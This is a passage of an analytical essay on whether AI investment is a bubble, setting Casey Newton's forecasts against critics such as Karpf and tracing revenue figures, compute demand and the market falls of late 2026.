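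On this account, the adoption of AI in schools is a poor guide to its adoption at work. A student can start using a chatbot alone, at little or no cost, and a wrong answer rarely harms anyone else. An employer has to connect the tool to its records, check its output and take responsibility for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor added that AI often speeds up parts of a job that were not slowing it down. If a clinic is limited by how many doctors can legally sign prescriptions, writing notes faster will not let it treat many more patients. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the time saved to produce more work for each other.

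Newton's comparison still partly holds. The lawyer with her own ChatGPT account behaves much as students do, and the MIT findings suggest that she was typical. Individuals can evidently take up AI quickly at work as well as at school. Profit comes more slowly because the employer has to change how it operates. Students likewise took up chatbots far faster than teachers redesigned their assignments.

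Defenders of AI can cite slow diffusion to argue that profits will still come, but late profits are worth less to investors. An investor who requires a return of 10 percent a year would pay 61 percent less today for a dollar of profit due in 15 years than for one due in five. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, companies that build for the demand they expect in 2030 could therefore lose investors a great deal of money, even if AI eventually becomes as important as electricity.

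### Paying customers and their profits

Newton had predicted that the first year of AI agents would mostly disappoint. In December, in Platformer's *11 predictions for 2026* (2025), he judged the result mixed. Consumer agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google struck him as "closer to a party trick than a useful tool", and they typically took 20 to 30 minutes to finish. Agents sold to businesses had done better. Sierra, whose agents handle customer service, had reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue, and Claude Code had reached $1 billion after six months. When he gave the Claude Code figure, Newton pointed readers to his ethics disclosure.

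He had also found language models much better at helping with his own work, including research briefs, fact-checking and copyediting. Programmers reported larger gains. But he wrote that AI still had not changed most people's jobs very much.

The successes fit the MIT findings better than the 95 percent headline would suggest, because Challapally and colleagues had found that AI worked for some uses, including code generation and handling customer calls. Both are relatively easy to check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them, and a company can count how many callers needed a human afterward. A programmer can also start using an agent without waiting for the rest of the company to reorganize.

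The sales figures are firmer evidence than interviews, since customers were paying. But they don't show whether buyers earned a return, and buyers may pay for a year because they fear falling behind. They also leave out the cost of the compute needed to run the agents. Together the two products had annualized revenue of $1.1 billion, about 0.3 percent of the $330 billion a year that the largest companies were spending on capital projects. Claude Code was still small but growing quickly, and the case for the capital spending depended on that kind of growth continuing and spreading beyond programming.

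Outside programming, AI use was still limited in 2026. About half of American employees used AI once a year or not at all, according to Gallup figures in Fortune's *Why are workers resisting AI* (2026). Among people who used it at least a few times a year, about seven in ten leaders said it had made them more efficient, but only a little over half of those without management duties said the same. Leaders may spend more time on the writing and summarizing that chatbots do well. They also decide what to buy, so a company's spending could reflect their experience more than their staff's.

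Few companies reported higher profits, either. In *The state of AI in 2025*, a survey the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 39 percent of companies reported some effect from AI on operating profit. This is far above 5 percent, but the threshold was much lower because any effect counted. The figure is also a share of companies, so it does not show how much they gained. The other 61 percent are a problem for companies that sell AI, because customers that see no effect on their profits have little reason to accept higher prices.

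## How a useful technology can still be a bubble

In 2025 technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, although most of their business customers saw no effect on profit. Newton explained the spending on September 26, in Hard Fork's *The Great A.I. Build-Out + H-1B Visa Chaos* (2025). He argued that if a company builds software that automates vast amounts of labor, big employers will no longer need thousands of their workers, and the builder will recoup even an enormous investment. He expected at least one company to manage this, but probably not three or seven. He thought the market would be winner-take-most, with one or a few firms earning nearly all the profit, so he understood why companies were all fighting for position.

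In the same episode, Roose observed that the heads of the largest technology companies were saying almost in unison that cost did not matter, and that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg worried more about investing too little than too much. Newton's argument gives a reason for that attitude, but it also implies that most of the companies will lose their money.

### A race that loses money

In an invented example, five companies can each spend $100 billion on a race to automate office work. One entrant will earn profits worth $400 billion, and the other companies will earn nothing from AI. Each entrant is equally likely to win. A company that stays out while others race loses $40 billion of its existing business to rivals with better products, but a company that races keeps its existing business even if it does not win.

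| | Average result for one company | Result for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody races | $0 | $0 |
| All five race | Loses $20 billion | Lose $100 billion |
| Four race, one stays out | Racers break even; the other loses $40 billion | Lose $40 billion |

A company that expects the other four to race should join them, because an average loss of $20 billion is better than a certain loss of $40 billion. It should also race if the others hold back, since it would then make $300 billion. So all five race, and together they spend $500 billion to earn $400 billion, even though the technology works well. The investor David Cahn described a real version of this race in July 2024. In a passage Willison quoted, he wrote that each time Microsoft raises its spending, Amazon has a reason to raise its own, and vice versa.

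This reasoning does not apply to OpenAI, which had no older business to protect. A startup in the example needs a 25 percent chance of winning to break even. If five startups each put their chances at 30 percent, each expects to make $20 billion, but the five estimates add up to 150 percent and cannot all be right. If investors believed all five, they would pay up to $120 billion for each startup's prospects, or $600 billion in total, for profits of $400 billion. That is at least a mild bubble by Newton's 2024 definition. Buying shares in all five would not help, because it would guarantee a share of the overall loss.

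The argument depends on the winner keeping its lead. That seems difficult, since Newton predicted that the big AI companies would stay competitive with one another in 2025, and in December he counted that prediction as correct. If rivals can match the best model within months, they will compete on price, and customers will get much of the $400 billion. Marcus had the same worry when he wrote that language models lack a moat. But a market can support several profitable firms, as cloud computing does, and if AI does too, fewer of the bets would fail than Newton expected.

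### The December forecast

Newton's first prediction for 2026, published in Platformer in December 2025, was that "the AI bubble won't burst." He expected talk of a bubble to continue all year and allowed for "some spectacular flameouts". He had in mind startups that charged businesses $50 per user per month, which could lose their customers if the leading labs' models became good enough to use directly. He also predicted that some public companies would lose tens of billions of dollars trying to catch up, and he thought Meta was unlikely to succeed. But he expected 2026 to end more or less as 2025 had, with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and perhaps Elon Musk's xAI competing for the lead.

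He made this forecast when prices were very high. According to the same issue, OpenAI had reportedly held talks to raise money at a valuation of as much as $830 billion, about 64 times its revenue for the year.

Newton ended the prediction with a point from Benedict Evans. Evans wrote that AI may be working very well and may go on to change the world, but that this does not rule out a bubble and is "generally the kind of thing that *causes* bubbles". Newton told readers to internalize that point if they wanted to prepare for 2026.

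A product usually has to be useful to attract a trillion dollars. A useful product gives investors real sales growth to extrapolate, and nobody can tell in advance where the growth will stop. It also attracts competitors, who may each build enough to serve most of the market. Paul Kedrosky, an investor who considers AI one of the largest infrastructure bubbles in history, used railroads as his example in The Ringer's *yes ai is a bubble there is no question* (2026). He called railroads "a very good idea" and said they lasted, unlike Beanie Babies.

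Several economists and officials also think AI may be a bubble and still be useful. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, hoped AI would raise productivity across economies but warned that not every company would win, according to the BBC's *Bank of England warns of AI bubble risk*. The economist Jared Bernstein told Krugman (2026), in *bubbel trubbel*, that AI was "probably a bubble" and also likely to make workers significantly more productive.

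Evans's point refutes the argument that AI works and therefore cannot be in a bubble. But it does not show that AI is in one, since many useful technologies spread without a bubble.

By December 2025 Newton was also using the word "bubble" more loosely. In August 2024 he had defined a bubble by prices and profits, and largely doubted that AI was one. In his forecast he assumes there is a bubble, but doesn't specify how far prices would have to fall for it to have burst. He predicts which companies will be in the lead instead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could keep their positions even if their shareholders lost half their money, so his forecast could come true during a crash by the standards of his 2024 column.

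### Railroads and subsidized demand

In spring 2026, Newton wrote in Platformer that he thought the AI bubble resembled railroads more than crypto. The article, *We may now know what kind of AI bubble this is*, was subtitled "Think railroads, not crypto". He knew the crypto bubble well from his podcast with Roose. Newton recalled in *What was Hard Fork?* (2026) that they had pitched the show during the crypto mania of 2021, expecting to cover efforts to rebuild the internet on the blockchain. One of its first episodes was instead about the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX.

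Newton described a railroad bubble as one in which "massive overbuilding and speculation may lead to periodic crashes and flameouts", but the product goes on to transform commerce and productivity. This is compatible with his 2024 definition, because a railroad can ruin its shareholders and still carry freight for a century. But the 2024 definition is about whether investors will get their money back, while the railroad comparison is mostly about what everyone else will get from the technology.

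His main evidence, which he gave on Hard Fork, was that even the biggest companies lacked the resources to serve the demand for AI. Roose went further and said that the critics, who used to doubt that demand would ever pay for the data centers, now asked whether companies could build enough of them. For similar reasons, the journalist Derek Thompson had gone in April from thinking that AI was surely a bubble to thinking that, for now, it surely was not. Evans (2026) reported that week that Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet planned to spend about $700 billion on data centers in 2026, up from close to $400 billion in 2025 and $225 billion in 2024. All four had just announced dramatic growth in AI revenue.

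Dave Karpf replied in May. He agreed that AI, unlike crypto, has uses that create economic value, and he thought railroads were a decent analogy. But he accused Roose of confusing demand for compute with demand from customers who would pay what the compute costs. One of Karpf's students, who paid Anthropic $20 a month, had used Claude Code to build flash cards for a biology exam. Neither Karpf nor the student knew how much computing this took. Karpf wrote that the student would have made the cards by hand if they had cost him $500, and that even an extra $20 might have put him off.

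A company that can't meet demand at a low price can have spare capacity when it charges more. Suppose a service costs $40 a month per customer to run and sells for $20. A hundred people want it, but the company has capacity for 60, so it turns 40 away and tells investors that it must build more. If it raises the price to $40 and half of the hundred lose interest, it has 50 customers and some of its capacity sits idle. Karpf thought AI companies were in this position, and that they used the demand they had subsidized to raise money for more data centers.

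Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* supports both men. An expert interviewed for the article confirmed that compute was scarce, as Newton had said, but added that AI companies preferred limiting each customer's use to raising prices. The shortage is therefore partly a result of the price, and it doesn't show how many customers would stay if the price rose.

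Karpf overstated the subsidy, however, when he wrote that users pay for "practically none" of the compute. OpenAI's leaked accounts show that its customers as a whole paid more than they cost to serve. Some heavy users may still cost far more than they pay, because light users on the same flat subscription cover the difference. Investors were still paying for OpenAI's research and training.

He also claimed that AI companies had no interest in efficiency because soaring demand for compute helped them raise money. But the price of GPT-4-quality output had fallen steeply while OpenAI's margin rose, so the models had almost certainly become much cheaper to run.

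Revenue growth in 2026 supported Newton's view. Anthropic's revenue had tripled since the start of the year, according to *The World Can’t Keep Up With AI Labs*, which describes coding agents as the first AI product that people pay for regularly and at volume. It is hard to explain that growth by free trials. But Kedrosky told Thompson that the growth might be a "sugar high" that would fade once most software engineers had adopted the agents. And dshr (2026) argued in July that business customers were reconsidering their use of AI as the subsidies shrank.

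Much of the demand at the largest companies also came from other AI companies. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Demand Bubble* attributes the vast majority of their cloud revenue growth to AI companies' spending on compute. Alphabet had $467.6 billion of contracted but undelivered sales at the end of March, mostly for its cloud business, and om.co's *What I Learned about Hyperscalers’ AI Spend* (2026) says Anthropic is "almost certainly" one of the customers. In May, The Information's *AMD Revenue Jumps 38%, Anthropic’s $200B Google Deal* (2026) discussed a $200 billion commitment by Anthropic to Google Cloud. If Alphabet's total included all of that commitment, Anthropic accounted for 43 percent of it. Google has more orders than it can fill, but Anthropic's ability to pay for its share depends on its own customers and investors.

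Karpf also objected that the important question is how much value AI has relative to the debt behind it. He had made a similar argument a year earlier in *The AI economy is full of financial gimmicks*, where he pointed out that the telecom industry had revenue and real uses 25 years ago and was still in a bubble. Now he added the example of the 2008 financial crisis. Houses are useful, and there are still too few of them, but banks had built so much fragile finance on home loans that their failure nearly brought down the world economy.

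Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* similarly distinguishes bubbles that leave something useful behind from more damaging ones, such as the subprime mortgage bubble. Its example of a useful bubble is the 1990s boom in fiber-optic cable, which became the backbone of today's internet after the companies that laid it went bankrupt. Data centers are less durable because Nvidia chips and systems make up more than half the cost of a new site and go out of date much faster than cable or railroad track. If AI companies have overbuilt, later users will inherit the buildings and power connections but not many years of cheap computing.

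J.P. Morgan estimated that the AI industry would need about $650 billion in annual revenue to earn a 10 percent return on its capital expenditure, according to *The AI Bubble*, an essay on the site No One's Happy. That is about 50 times OpenAI's 2025 revenue, and the amount needed rises as companies build more. Rapid revenue growth could close the gap, but a shortage of compute is not evidence that it will.

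Newton does not appear to have answered Karpf. In October, Newton and Roose (2026) used *Introducing Machine Gods* to set out the "AI realism" they planned to bring to their new podcast. They described skeptics as people who think critical flaws will keep language models from reaching anything like superintelligence. Karpf's objection does not depend on such flaws, because even an excellent model can cost more than people will pay for it.

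### The forecast by early December 2026

Newton's forecast looked safe until the fall of 2026. The Nasdaq set a record on October 6, but on November 5, two days after the midterm elections, it fell 5.5 percent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) attributed the drop to fears that a stronger Democratic Party would bring tougher scrutiny of AI and delay data centers. AMD fell 17 percent that day and Nvidia fell 9 percent.

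Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the following week in a scandal. By November 17 the company had lost nearly 40 percent of its value since October, according to Thompson's *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (2026). On November 20 its shares fell another 14 percent and the Nasdaq lost its remaining gains for the year, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The Nasdaq-100, an index of the exchange's largest companies outside finance, briefly fell more than 20 percent below its recent high.

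Commentators disagreed about whether this was the end. Marcus (2026), in *Game over, man*, thought the bubble had finally popped. He noted that Oracle's stock had fallen about 61 percent since he called its OpenAI deal "peak bubble" in September 2025, and he expected Nvidia to stop financing the rest of the industry. Thompson answered no to the question in his title. The economist Dean Baker, who welcomed the fall, thought the bubble was deflating quickly but might partly recover.

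Newton's forecast, as he worded it, has held so far. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still have the strongest public models, people have talked about a bubble all year, and the Nasdaq was back near its level at the end of 2025. The losses of November 2026 were far smaller than those of the dot-com crash, Newton's standard example of a bubble bursting, in which the Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value. But anyone who bought Nvidia shares in October could reasonably say that a bubble had burst. OpenAI's $830 billion valuation is harder to check because its shares do not trade on an exchange.

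Newton's prediction of flameouts has held up less clearly. Character.AI, one of the startups in his 2024 column, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In December a buyer won its platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company did flame out, but it doesn't clearly fit Newton's expectation that the leading labs would take business customers from startups, because it sold companionship to consumers and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users.

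The November losses also did not show whether Newton or Karpf had the better explanation, because an election, a scandal and doubts about returns all pushed prices down at once. In *The AI Bubble*, Baker (2026) thought Huang's conduct mattered less than the discovery that Nvidia had sold tens of billions of dollars of chips to Chinese front companies. None of this shows how many customers would keep using AI at full price.

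One year without a crash would have been weak evidence in any case. Suppose a railroad bubble has a 20 percent chance of bursting in a given year, and one like 2008's has a 30 percent chance. Either would probably last the year, so someone who first thought the two equally likely should raise the probability of the railroad kind only from 50 to 53 percent after the bubble survives.

The Bank of England's warning of November 26 is more directly relevant to the comparison with 2008. The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", and concludes that stress in one area is more likely to spread to another. The Bank estimates that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing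 Poses Threat* (2026). Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank still considered share prices stretched on some measures.

Companies on the Nasdaq had lost more than $4 trillion in value the week before, though prices had since partly recovered. The Bank found limited damage to other markets, which is mildly reassuring. But the losses fell on shareholders, who have no right to get their money back. The 2008 crisis spread through loans that borrowers could not repay, and the AI companies' lenders have not yet faced such defaults.
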